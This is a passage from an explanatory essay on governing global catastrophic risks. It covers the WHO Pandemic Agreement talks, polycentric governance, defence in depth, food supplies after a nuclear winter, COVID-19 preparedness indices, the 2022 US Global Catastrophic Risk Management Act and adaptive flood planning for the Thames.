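The more ambitious reform is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Its central element is a system for *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

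In the made-up reporting game, this corresponds to trying to change the payoffs. It also has a precedent. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in the winter of 2006–07 because it expected companies abroad to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. In 2011, countries agreed on a framework for pandemic influenza, under which WHO signs contracts with manufacturers that benefit from the shared samples.

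For other pathogens, countries left the details to an annex, which they have not finished. The Agreement opens for signature only after they adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional organisation for the Americas. So by early December 2026 no country had been able to sign or ratify the Agreement, which needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

WHO (2025) expected to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators needed more time, and the Assembly extended the deadline to May 2027.

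The main dispute is over what countries get in return for sharing pathogen samples and data. Nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the September talks wanted enforceable contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). The African countries have proposed that countries or regions keep control of the samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. Pakistan has argued that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union's negotiator has warned that ideological polarisation over access could derail the whole Agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*).

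Basic definitions are also unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, lists disagreements about which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. But in November, after two weeks of talks, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The target is still May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

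Developing countries seem right that the benefits have to be dependable. If a company can decide during a pandemic whether to share its vaccines, the promise of vaccines does little to offset what a country loses by reporting an outbreak. Another advantage of contracts is that US companies could still sign them with WHO, even though the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the negotiations in January 2025.

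Contracts would also slow research if every use of a pathogen required paperwork first. In a fast outbreak, researchers in many countries need the genetic sequence within days, and cooperation is supposed to help them get it quickly.

### One centre or many?

One response is to give a world body real power over states. The main alternative is *polycentric governance*, in which many overlapping centres of decision act partly independently. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued for this approach to climate change because cities, regions and countries could start without waiting for a global treaty, learn from one another and build trust as they went.

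A central authority struggles to act when its most powerful members disagree. In March 2020, the UN Secretary-General called for a global ceasefire so countries could fight COVID-19. The Security Council, which can issue binding orders, did not back him until 1 July, partly because China and the United States disagreed over whether the resolution should mention the World Health Organization. A central authority can also impose the same mistake everywhere, leaving no different policy to compare it with.

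Polycentric governance is bad at stopping free riders, as Ostrom herself acknowledged, and at making separate efforts add up. The UN's climate secretariat keeps a database of pledges by cities, companies and other groups, but Rhodes and Kemp note that the secretariat has no mandate to compare or criticise them. A city can therefore miss its target without consequences.

Independent decisions can also make a shortage worse. In early March 2020, Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, and France requisitioned its masks, while Italy was asking its neighbours for help. The national restrictions eased after the European Union introduced a common export rule later that month. A central decision worked better here because one country's hoarding gave the others a reason to hoard.

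A mixture of the two usually makes more sense. Outbreak alerts and report formats are most useful if everyone shares them, so a central body should run them. Countries can try different responses and copy the ones that work, provided there is time and their choices don't harm others. Asteroid warning is already close to this model, with many independent observatories and one network that issues warnings. But it is easier than WHO's work, since governments have little reason to hide an asteroid.

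### Bridging organisations, trust and complexity leadership

Fisher and Sandberg end their paper with three processes they think would help the world move to a better form of governance. They write that these must be possible in any system that meets the five conditions, which makes them sound like extra conditions, but they give each one only a phrase and a citation. They promised a later paper on the three processes and on whether different cultures need different versions. It is unclear whether that paper ever appeared.

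*Bridging organisations* connect levels of government, places or time scales that would otherwise be handled separately. For example, WHO, the UN's food and agriculture agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health run a joint early warning system, because many human diseases start in animals. A bridging organisation with no authority may achieve little. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate environmental treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp found that it has struggled to do so.

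*Trust* matters most where countries can't check what others are doing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of about 500 people and a system of inspections, so its members don't have to take each other's word. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and no inspections. In 2022, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating it and asked the Security Council to investigate. The Council declined, largely for lack of evidence, according to Sundaram and Mani. Routine inspections might have given other countries a neutral record to judge the accusation against.

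*Complexity leadership* is a term from management research for leading by helping others to adapt and solve problems, instead of telling them what to do. The laboratory group that WHO set up during the 2003 SARS outbreak is a good example. WHO staff ran daily calls and a shared website, but the laboratories decided what to investigate, and within a month they had confirmed the cause of the disease. The laboratories all wanted the same answer and lost little by sharing their results. This style of leadership had not helped a few months earlier, when Chinese officials were concealing the first cases.

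## What must be prepared before a catastrophe?

WHO could assemble its SARS laboratories within days partly because it had built an outbreak network three years earlier. Fisher and Sandberg's fifth condition, resilience and preparedness, covers such investments. Some shocks arrive without warning however good the monitoring is, so societies have to pay for their defences in advance. Fisher and Sandberg think persuading those in power to do so may be the hardest problem.

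### Two meanings of resilience

Fisher and Sandberg use "resilience" for two abilities. One is returning to the old state after a shock, as a hospital does when it runs on a generator until the power comes back. The other is adapting to a new state when the old one is gone. If a volcanic eruption cooled Canada for several years, wheat farmers there couldn't restore their normal harvests and would need other crops or other work.

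For the first ability, Fisher and Sandberg cite a 2019 proposal by Luby and Arthur for surviving biological disasters, which includes urban farms and local sources of water and power. A single failure can disable one central plant but not hundreds of scattered ones. But urban farms also need sunlight, so they would help little after the eruption.

*No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions would cope best with seven kinds of catastrophe, found no region resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food were among the most common advantages, but according to the review, such advantages often conflict. For example, an island can close its borders to a virus, but it may run out of imported fuel and machine parts if trade stops for years. A government that calls itself resilient therefore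 needs to specify which disaster it means and which services would keep running.

### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a risk must get through before it can cause human extinction:

1. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting.
2. *Response* stops it from growing to a global scale.
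3. *Resilience* lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild.

Against an engineered virus, the layers might be laboratory security, then quarantine and vaccines, then isolated communities with their own food. The chance of extinction from a given risk is

*p = c × g × e*

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it gets past resilience after that.

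Halving any of the three factors halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors advise funders to compare how many times they could halve each one. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global almost at once, so they would put the money into deflection and food supplies rather than into lowering g. For most risks, they expect the first improvements to each layer to be the cheapest, so they recommend spreading a large budget over all three. With a small budget, it might be better to concentrate on one layer. Their argument supports preparedness in general, but it doesn't show that every risk needs it.

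Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now add a 1% chance of an event that defeats all three at once, such as a great power war that ends inspections of laboratories, destroys vaccine factories and cuts off food supplies:

*0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%*

| | Independent layers | With a 1% shared cause |
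|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 10% | 10.9% |
| Response fails, given that prevention has failed | 10% | 18.3% |
| Resilience fails, given that both have failed | 10% | 55.2% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 1.1% |

With the shared cause, the resilience layer would still pass about 89% of routine tests but fail in more than half of the cases where people needed it. Halving each layer's own failure rate to 5% would lower the total only from 1.10% to 1.01%, while halving the chance of the war would lower it to 0.60%.

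Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave interactions between the layers out of their analysis. They discuss shared causes separately, as *risk factors* that weaken many defences without threatening extinction themselves. Their historical example is the deadliest accident in aviation, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the take-off runway. They also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on computers.

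### Food without sunlight

Soot or dust high in the atmosphere could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In 2022, Xia and colleagues modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, calorie production from the main crops fell by about 90% within four years, and they estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve. The amount of soot is disputed. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that far less soot would stay aloft than earlier studies had assumed.

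The simplest preparation is to stockpile food. A person who needs 2,100 calories a day could get them from about 0.6 kilograms of grain, so 8 billion people would need about 1.75 billion tonnes a year. The world's cereal stocks were about 900 million tonnes in 2025, which would last roughly six months if people shared them perfectly and fed none to animals. At $250 a tonne, each further year of grain would cost about $440 billion, excluding storage, and buying that much would push the price up. A five-year reserve would cost more than $2 trillion.

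Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to produce food in the dark and cold:

- *Different crops.* Farmers could move hardy crops towards the equator, or plant varieties that ripen quickly in cool weather. In 2025, Shi and colleagues estimated that suitable maize varieties would raise production by about 10% compared with no adaptation. The seeds would have to be ready beforehand, so they proposed storing regional kits of them.
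- *Seaweed.* Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that tropical seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of it would have to go to animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat it in large amounts.
- *Microbial protein.* Some bacteria feed on natural gas, and factories can dry them into a protein-rich powder. García Martínez and colleagues calculated in 2022 that building such factories around the clock could meet 7–11% of the world's protein needs after a year, at a retail price of $3–5 per kilogram.

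None of these would be producing much food by the time the existing grain ran out, so a larger stockpile would mainly serve to cover the gap. A few extra months of grain would cost far less than a five-year reserve.

The seaweed and protein estimates come largely from researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that exists to promote such foods. They show what is technically possible if factories, shipping and energy supplies still work. A volcanic eruption might leave most of these intact, but a nuclear war could destroy them as well as block the sun. Microbial protein is therefore a more convincing plan for an eruption than for a nuclear war.

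### Did prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

In October 2019, shortly before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second, but neither did well in 2020. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' early death rates with their scores on this index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that WHO runs. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly higher death rates, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.37.

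The most thorough early test was by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They worked in three stages:

1. They estimated each country's infections per person and the share of infected people who died, correcting for unreported deaths. They then adjusted both for conditions that governments could not quickly change, including age, income and population density.
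2. They checked whether the adjusted figures were related to 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of healthcare capacity and ten social and political conditions.
3. They looked at whether trust and corruption were related to vaccination and to how much people reduced their movements.

The preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either infections or the death rate among infected people. Higher trust, however, was associated with fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for people's trust in one another would have cut them by about 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%). But trusting societies differ from others in many ways, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

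Later studies were more favorable to the indices. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55. Judging the indices by the first wave would therefore have been premature, though the study covered a small group of fairly similar countries.

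Incomplete counting was another problem, because well-prepared countries also tend to count deaths better. Suppose 100 people per 100,000 die in one country and 150 in another. If the first counts 90% of its deaths and the second only 40%, their official rates are 90 and 60, so the country with the lower true death rate reports the higher one.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues corrected for missing data. In the raw figures 300 days into the epidemic, a higher index score was associated with a 3% higher death rate. After the correction, the same difference in score was associated with a 7% lower death rate, and after they also adjusted for age, a 10% lower one. Some of the team had helped produce the index, so an independent check would be valuable.

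These corrections can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues had also adjusted for age and unreported deaths. Age may also matter less than it seems, since Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for it barely changed how a selection of countries ranked. Income is more likely to distort the results. Richer countries tended to have lower excess mortality in Madden's data (rank correlation −0.69), and they also tend to score well on preparedness. A study that doesn't adjust for income may therefore attribute the benefits of wealth to preparedness, but adjusting for it may remove part of the benefit of being prepared.

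Preparedness probably helped, but by much less than the rankings suggested. The indices mostly measure capacity, such as laboratories and written plans, which a government can have but fail to use. Britain had a detailed pandemic plan, but its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because the plan was for influenza.

### What a government needs in place

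We can test the fifth condition by turning it into institutional requirements. An office must be responsible for preparing, and its funding must not depend on whether a disaster has been in the news. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, which is funded by a levy on energy, is a good model. It stocks fuel, medical supplies and months' worth of grain. The agency opened its stores of protective equipment in March 2020. Its head lost his job a few weeks later, after it bought Chinese masks that were unsuitable for hospitals, so an office with a budget can still perform badly under pressure.

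Exercises can reveal such weaknesses beforehand, but they help only if somebody then fixes the weaknesses. In 2016, a British exercise called Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Officials had still not acted on many of its lessons when COVID-19 arrived. Legis1 describes a Congressional Research Service analysis that found no formal federal system in the United States for tracking what officials learn from national exercises, the latest of which began in April 2026.

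Plans also have to work for hazards that nobody has foreseen. Planners can prepare for these by starting from what people would lose, such as electricity, clean water or food imports, and working out how to replace it. A plan for feeding a city whose port has closed is useful whether the cause is a cyberattack, a war or a storm.

### The US law of 2022

The United States has put several of these ideas into law. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. Under the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have to do the following:

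1. Report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risks within a year, and every ten years after that. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years.
2. Add an annex to federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, including food, water, shelter and communications.
3. Test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex.
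4. Report to Congress on the results within a year of the exercise.

The annex is an unusually serious plan for the worst case. Its planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. These assumptions describe several layers of protection failing at once from a shared cause, and they apply whatever that cause is.

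The Act is much weaker on authority and money. The original bill would have set up a committee of federal agencies to assess the risks, according to *Senate Report 117-254*, but the final version dropped the committee. The Act provides no funding, and it gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for the department and published it in late October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the first report. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall over the next decade, and the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to rise. The risk from artificial intelligence also appeared to be rising, but they were too uncertain to say by how much.

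Although Congress had asked for likelihoods, the assessment focused on how each disaster might unfold and how good the evidence was. It argued that ranking such different risks by a single number would hide more than it revealed. It estimated that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years, which implies a chance of about 0.2% in the Act's 30-year period, but published estimates for nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. This approach fits the condition of recognition well, but it gives Congress less help in deciding how much to spend on each risk.

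They also judged planning for response and recovery "not applicable" to artificial intelligence, because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. But planning is still possible, since people would need food, water and communications whatever caused the disaster. The Act's own annex is based on that idea.

It is unclear whether the department has ever added the annex. The Act sets no deadline for it. The exercise is due a year after the annex, and the final report a year after the exercise, so neither comes due unless the department adds the annex.

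In January 2025, President Trump called for dissolving FEMA in its current form (Congressional Research Service, *The FEMA Act of 2025*, 2026), and members of Congress have since introduced several bills to reform it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, added FEMA's disaster workforce to its list of high-risk government programmes in February 2025. GAO has also found that governments at every level still struggle to prepare for large disasters, nearly 20 years after Congress overhauled the system in response to Hurricane Katrina. Hurricanes and wildfires are much smaller than the catastrophes the Act covers, and they leave most of the country able to help.

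The law does not require anyone to update the 2024 findings, even for the fastest-changing hazards, until the next assessment is due in December 2033.

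## Which governance designs meet the five conditions?

The US law of 2022 requires new findings only once every ten years, however fast the risks change. Other designs make revision depend on what people observe. Fisher and Sandberg compared their five conditions with fourteen proposals for governing complex systems, from fields as different as flood control and supply chain management. They judged that three proposals meet all five conditions and two more come very close.

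Six of the fourteen have an entry in every column of their table:

| Proposal | Recognition | Flexibility and speed | Monitoring and action | Cooperation and coordination | Resilience and preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between control and emergence | + | + | + | + | + |
| Adaptive policies for deep uncertainty | + | + | + (implicit) | + | + |
| Dynamic adaptive policy pathways | + | + | + | + | + |
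| Resilience thinking | + | + | + | + (but not far enough) | + |
| Sensitive intervention points | + | +? | + | + | + |
| Reframed decision theory | +? | +? | +? | +? | +? |

Adaptive policies, the pathways method, and the balance between control and emergence meet all five conditions. Resilience thinking and sensitive intervention points come close. Among the rest, planning for multiple plausible futures received four plus signs, while dispersed authority received only one.

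### How reliable are the scores?

Fisher and Sandberg scored the designs themselves and never state what a design needs to get a plus sign. Their explanations suggest that the standard varied. They accept the balance between control and emergence because it is "compatible with" the five conditions. That test is very easy to pass. Even a world government would pass, since its leaders could in principle be humble, quick and well prepared. Adaptive policies count as meeting the fifth condition because they are "able to incorporate" investment in resilience, whether or not anyone makes that investment.

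The table is also inconsistent with the text. In the text, sensitive intervention points fit the second, third and fourth conditions but don't strictly require recognition or preparedness. In the table, they have a plain plus sign for both recognition and preparedness, and their only question mark is for flexibility and speed. The text doesn't discuss reframed decision theory, which has five question marks in the table.

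The table records two experts' opinions, so readers have to judge the designs on their merits. If several people had separately scored the proposals against a written standard, readers could check how often the scorers agreed.

### Control, resilience and intervention points

The idea of balancing control and emergence comes from a 2001 study of supply networks by Thomas Choi and colleagues. A car maker chooses its direct suppliers, but those firms choose their own suppliers, and nobody designs the whole network. Managers can hold every firm to detailed rules, or let firms act on their own initiative and let good practices spread. Choi and colleagues argued that too much control stifles innovation, while too little makes the network too unpredictable for managers to plan.

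The United States got this balance wrong in both directions in 2020. In February, regulators kept most laboratories from using their own COVID-19 tests while the CDC's official test was giving faulty results. In March they let companies sell antibody tests without a review, and in May they tightened the rules because many of those tests were inaccurate. The advice to find a balance is sensible, but regulators couldn't have used it in either month to work out whether their rules were too strict or too loose.

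Resilience thinking comes from ecology. Carl Folke and colleagues define resilience as the capacity of a society and its environment to keep changing and adapting "yet remain within critical thresholds". This is broader than recovering from a shock. Small parts of a system may have to change completely for the larger system to survive, as when a coal-mining region moves to other industries and so helps limit global warming. Supporters recommend keeping economies and ecosystems diverse, planning for likely changes and learning from recent ones. Fisher and Sandberg's main doubt is about cooperation, because laws or customs might build in resilience without it.

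A sensitive intervention point is a place or moment where feedback amplifies a small push. Doyne Farmer and colleagues, who proposed the idea for climate policy, distinguish a *kick*, which moves a system along under its existing rules, from a *shift*, which changes the rules. Early subsidies for solar panels were a kick. They increased production, which lowered costs, and the lower costs then increased demand without further help.

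Feedback amplifies mistakes as well. Fisher and Sandberg give the example of cane toads, which became pests themselves after Australians introduced them to control pests in sugar cane fields. They recommend intervention points mainly as a tool within other designs.

### Deep uncertainty

Fisher and Sandberg consider adaptive policies the most promising of the fourteen proposals. Adaptive policies are meant for *deep uncertainty*, which exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things:

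- the right model of how the system works;
- the probabilities to put into it;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Sea level rise involves all three. Scientists disagree about how quickly the Antarctic ice sheet could break up, so they can't agree on the odds of a two-metre rise. People who live by a river may also disagree about how much of their view to give up for a higher flood wall.

Fisher and Sandberg describe three sensible responses, which a government can combine. *Resistance* means planning for the worst case, for example by building the highest wall now. *Resilience* means ensuring a quick recovery whatever happens, perhaps by building homes that dry out easily. *Adaptation* means preparing to change the policy if conditions get worse, for example by building a lower wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one.

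A made-up example shows what adaptation can save. Suppose the high wall costs £100 million. The lower wall costs £60 million, and raising it later would cost another £60 million. If there is a 30% chance that the city will need the extra height, the expected cost of adapting is

*60 + 0.3 × 60 = £78 million*

That is £22 million less than building high at once. But suppose that when the time comes, there is a chance q that nobody raises the wall, and the city suffers a £500 million flood:

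*60 + 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 60 + q × 500]*

This comes to about £91 million if q is 10% and £104 million if q is 20%. If q is above about 17%, the city would do better to build the high wall now. The case for adaptive policies therefore depends on how reliably governments follow through.

Warren Walker and colleagues try to make follow-through more likely by deciding as much as possible at the start. In their method, planners adopt a basic policy, list the ways it could fail, and protect against the most likely ones immediately. For the others, they choose signs to watch and triggers for action. The response to a trigger can range from a small correction to a complete rethink.

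### The pathways method, step by step

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Walker and colleagues extended adaptive policies in 2013 into *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. The main addition is a map of which actions can follow which, and of when each one would stop being good enough. Fisher and Sandberg reproduce its ten steps, which might work like this for a town on a tidal river:

1. *Describe the situation, the objectives and the uncertainties.* The town wants at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding each year, and doesn't know how fast the sea will rise.
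2. *Analyse the problem with transient scenarios*, which follow conditions year by year instead of describing only the end of the century.
3. *Identify possible actions*, such as higher walls, a barrier or land set aside to flood.
4. *Estimate each action's "sell-by date"*, when it will no longer meet the objective, and look again for weaknesses and opportunities. A higher wall might last until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, which could be in 2060 or 2100.
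5. *Draw the map of pathways.* The town could raise the wall and build a barrier later, but once it has built houses on the spare land, it can't use that land to store floodwater.
6. *Select one or more preferred pathways.*
7. *Decide on contingency actions and triggers.* If the sea rises by 30 centimetres, the town starts designing the barrier.
8. *Write the plan.*
9. *Carry it out*, starting with the actions that can't wait.
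10. *Monitor*, and take the contingency actions when the triggers call for them.

Fisher and Sandberg match four of their conditions to particular steps: recognition to steps 1 and 2, flexibility and speed to step 4, preparedness to step 7, and monitoring and action to step 10. The match for speed is loose, because estimating when a wall will become too low doesn't help anyone decide quickly. They don't match cooperation to a step, but count it as met because nobody could carry out the plan without it. However, a method that requires cooperation doesn't necessarily produce it.

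### London's flood plan

The best-known working example is the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the Environment Agency, England's main flood authority, launched in 2012. It predates the ten-step version but works in much the same way. London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, in operation since 1982. Engineers close it when they expect a dangerously high tide. Walls upstream keep out ordinary tides, and higher walls downstream have to hold back storm tides on their own. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the plan benefits 1.42 million people.

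The planners set out several pathways rather than commit to one forecast of sea level, and they tied the main works to measurements. *An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) describes the pathways as adaptable to a rise of more than 4 metres and is the source of the thresholds below. The deadlines come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

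| Measurement | Threshold | Work to finish before then | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000-year water level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 m | Raise downstream walls by 0.3–0.6 m | 2040 |
| Average barrier closures per year | 50 | Raise upstream walls by about 0.5 m | 2050 |
| 1-in-1,000-year water level at the barrier | 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the barrier; raise downstream walls by a further 1–1.5 m | 2070 |

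The water has a 0.1% chance of reaching a 1-in-1,000-year level in any given year. The heights are measured from a fixed national reference point close to average sea level. Closures are limited because engineers need time between them to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would let engineers leave the barrier open on more high tides.

For the barrier itself, the Environment Agency lists seven options. Four of them have similar balances of costs and benefits:

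- upgrade the existing barrier;
- upgrade it later, and meanwhile let four areas of marsh fill with water during storm tides;
- build a new barrier with one set of gates at Long Reach, further downstream;
- build the same kind of barrier at Gravesend Reach, further downstream still.

The other three have a second set of gates, plus locks to let boats through, at either of the new sites or the present one. The agency can't justify their cost on current projections, though it expects to need such a barrier by 2120.

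Keeping these options open is itself expensive, because until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for all of them in an area where demand for land is very high. It is considering 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 square kilometres at Gravesend Reach. The flood storage option also depends on better forecasts, because engineers would have to know which tides to let into the marshes.

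### When must somebody decide?

Each threshold in the Thames plan marks the point by which the work has to be finished, so the decision must come much earlier. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, an earlier paper on planning for the estuary, includes a diagram of how to find the date:

*latest decision date = expected date of reaching the threshold − time needed to plan and build*

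Suppose the defences can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea level rise and a replacement takes 30 years:

| Rise per year | Years until the threshold | Years left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 80 | 50 |
| 10 mm | 40 | 10 |

Doubling the rate of rise halves the time until the threshold but cuts the time left to decide by 80%, so a cautious planner assumes a rate at the fast end of the plausible range. Errors in the estimated building time matter just as much. If the work took 40 years instead of 30, a town facing the faster rise would have to decide immediately.

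Both kinds of error have affected London. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what changed in the plan's first full review:

- The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved forward from 2065 to 2050.
- The deadline for choosing a barrier option moved from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval.
- The time allowed for planning the downstream works rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

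With 15 years of planning, work on the downstream walls due in 2040 would have had to start by 2025, even if construction took no time.

The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. It published a summary of its latest monitoring review, which covers 15 years, on 6 August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page. Later that month The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build. If it took the full 30 years, the decision would have to be made between 2020 and 2030 at the latest, so the deadline may already have passed. The agency's guidance sets the deadline at 2040. Its head of flood management, Caroline Douglass, said the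 agency was "actively assessing options", including replacement.

The closures pose a more immediate problem. According to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, engineers closed the barrier only 4 times in the 1980s, but the number rose to 35 in the next decade and 75 in the one after that. In the wet winter of 2013–14 they closed it 50 times, mostly to relieve river flooding rather than to keep out the sea. That winter alone did not cross the threshold, because the threshold is an average. But The Greenwich Wire reports that officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. If that becomes the average, the upstream walls due in 2050 will be 15 years late under the plan's rule.

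The agency can postpone this by closing the barrier less often. In a *Guardian* article reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the oceanographer Ivan Haigh said that the barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if closures for river floods continued. He was fairly confident that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped those closures, improved its forecasts and eventually raised the walls. The agency plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods, and accepts that this will increase flood risk in parts of west London. This is a reasonable way to protect the barrier, but it also lets the body responsible for meeting the threshold influence the measurement. An outsider who watched only the number of closures might conclude that the danger was falling.

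### Do governments follow through?

The Thames plan gives fairly good evidence that an adaptive plan can be revised. The agency carried out its reviews, noticed that sea level rise was accelerating and brought a major deadline forward by 15 years, before any flood forced it to. The agency has much less of a record of carrying out the plan, since most of the expensive work is still to come, including a new barrier that would cost nearly eight times as much as the old one, adjusted for inflation.

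Fixed review dates have a mixed record elsewhere, but they can be useful even when officials miss them. US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality limits every five years since 1980. The agency set its limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after an environmental group had sued and a court had ordered a review. Without the legal deadline, the group would have had much less to sue over.

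*Adaptive management*, in which managers treat policies as experiments and learn from the results, has done worse. The fisheries scientist Carl Walters, one of its founders, reported in 2007 that most of more than 100 attempts to apply it to fisheries had failed. He attributed the failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work. Fisheries may be unusually difficult, because an experiment can require people to catch fewer fish. But if flood planners failed in even one attempt in six, the lower wall in the made-up example would lose its advantage.

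### Fast disasters and divided authority

A pathway works best when the danger grows slowly and is measurable. Sea level rises by millimetres a year, so even a 30-year project can start in time. A new disease can spread widely within weeks, while the most ambitious international target for developing a vaccine is 100 days. Governments starting from nothing would therefore be too late, whatever plausible number of cases they chose as a trigger. They would have to build the laboratories and factories, and agree on who could activate them, before the first case.

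Pathways also require somebody with the authority to act. The Environment Agency maintains only some of the estuary's flood defences, mostly downstream of the barrier. Other owners maintain the rest, mostly upstream, so the agency needs landowners and councils to help it meet the plan's deadlines. The agency can still get a lot done, partly because of a legal power that the planning method did not create. An 1879 law, since amended, requires many riverside owners in London to maintain their defences and allows the authorities to enforce this.

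Hawke's Bay in New Zealand shows how less clear authority can cause delays. Local panels used the pathways method to plan for coastal erosion and flooding, and made their recommendations in 2018. The three councils involved took until 2022 to agree on which of them would take charge, even though they were neighbours under the same national government and had courts and taxes to draw on.

States facing a global risk have none of these advantages. The ten steps do not cover how states should choose a pathway when they disagree, who should pay for it, or what should happen to a state that ignores a trigger. The Montreal Protocol is a better model here because its members combine regular scientific reviews with binding majority votes and payments to poorer countries.

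## Are the five conditions necessary, and are they enough?

The Montreal Protocol might not have worked without binding votes and payments to poorer countries, neither of which is among the five conditions. This suggests that the list is incomplete, which Fisher and Sandberg accept. They claim more firmly that all five are necessary for governing catastrophic risks effectively.

*Necessary Conditions for a Safe Governance Space for Global Catastrophic Risks* bases its case that the five conditions are necessary on the features of complex adaptive networks, and offers no formal proof. For example, such networks can change suddenly and irreversibly, so those who govern them must be able to decide quickly. That step assumes that nothing else can substitute for a quick decision, but preparedness sometimes can. If infections double every three days, hospitals with room for 32 times the current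 number of patients can absorb a 15-day delay. To absorb a 30-day delay, they would need room for 1,024 times as many. Preparedness can therefore make up for a short delay, but the capacity needed for longer ones soon becomes unaffordable.

The argument for preparedness is partly circular. Fisher and Sandberg write that successful governance means "maximizing the chances of the best outcomes while preparing for the worst". If success includes preparing, then preparedness is necessary by definition. Testing whether it is necessary requires a separate measure of success, such as the number of people who die.

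### Exceptions that Fisher and Sandberg allow

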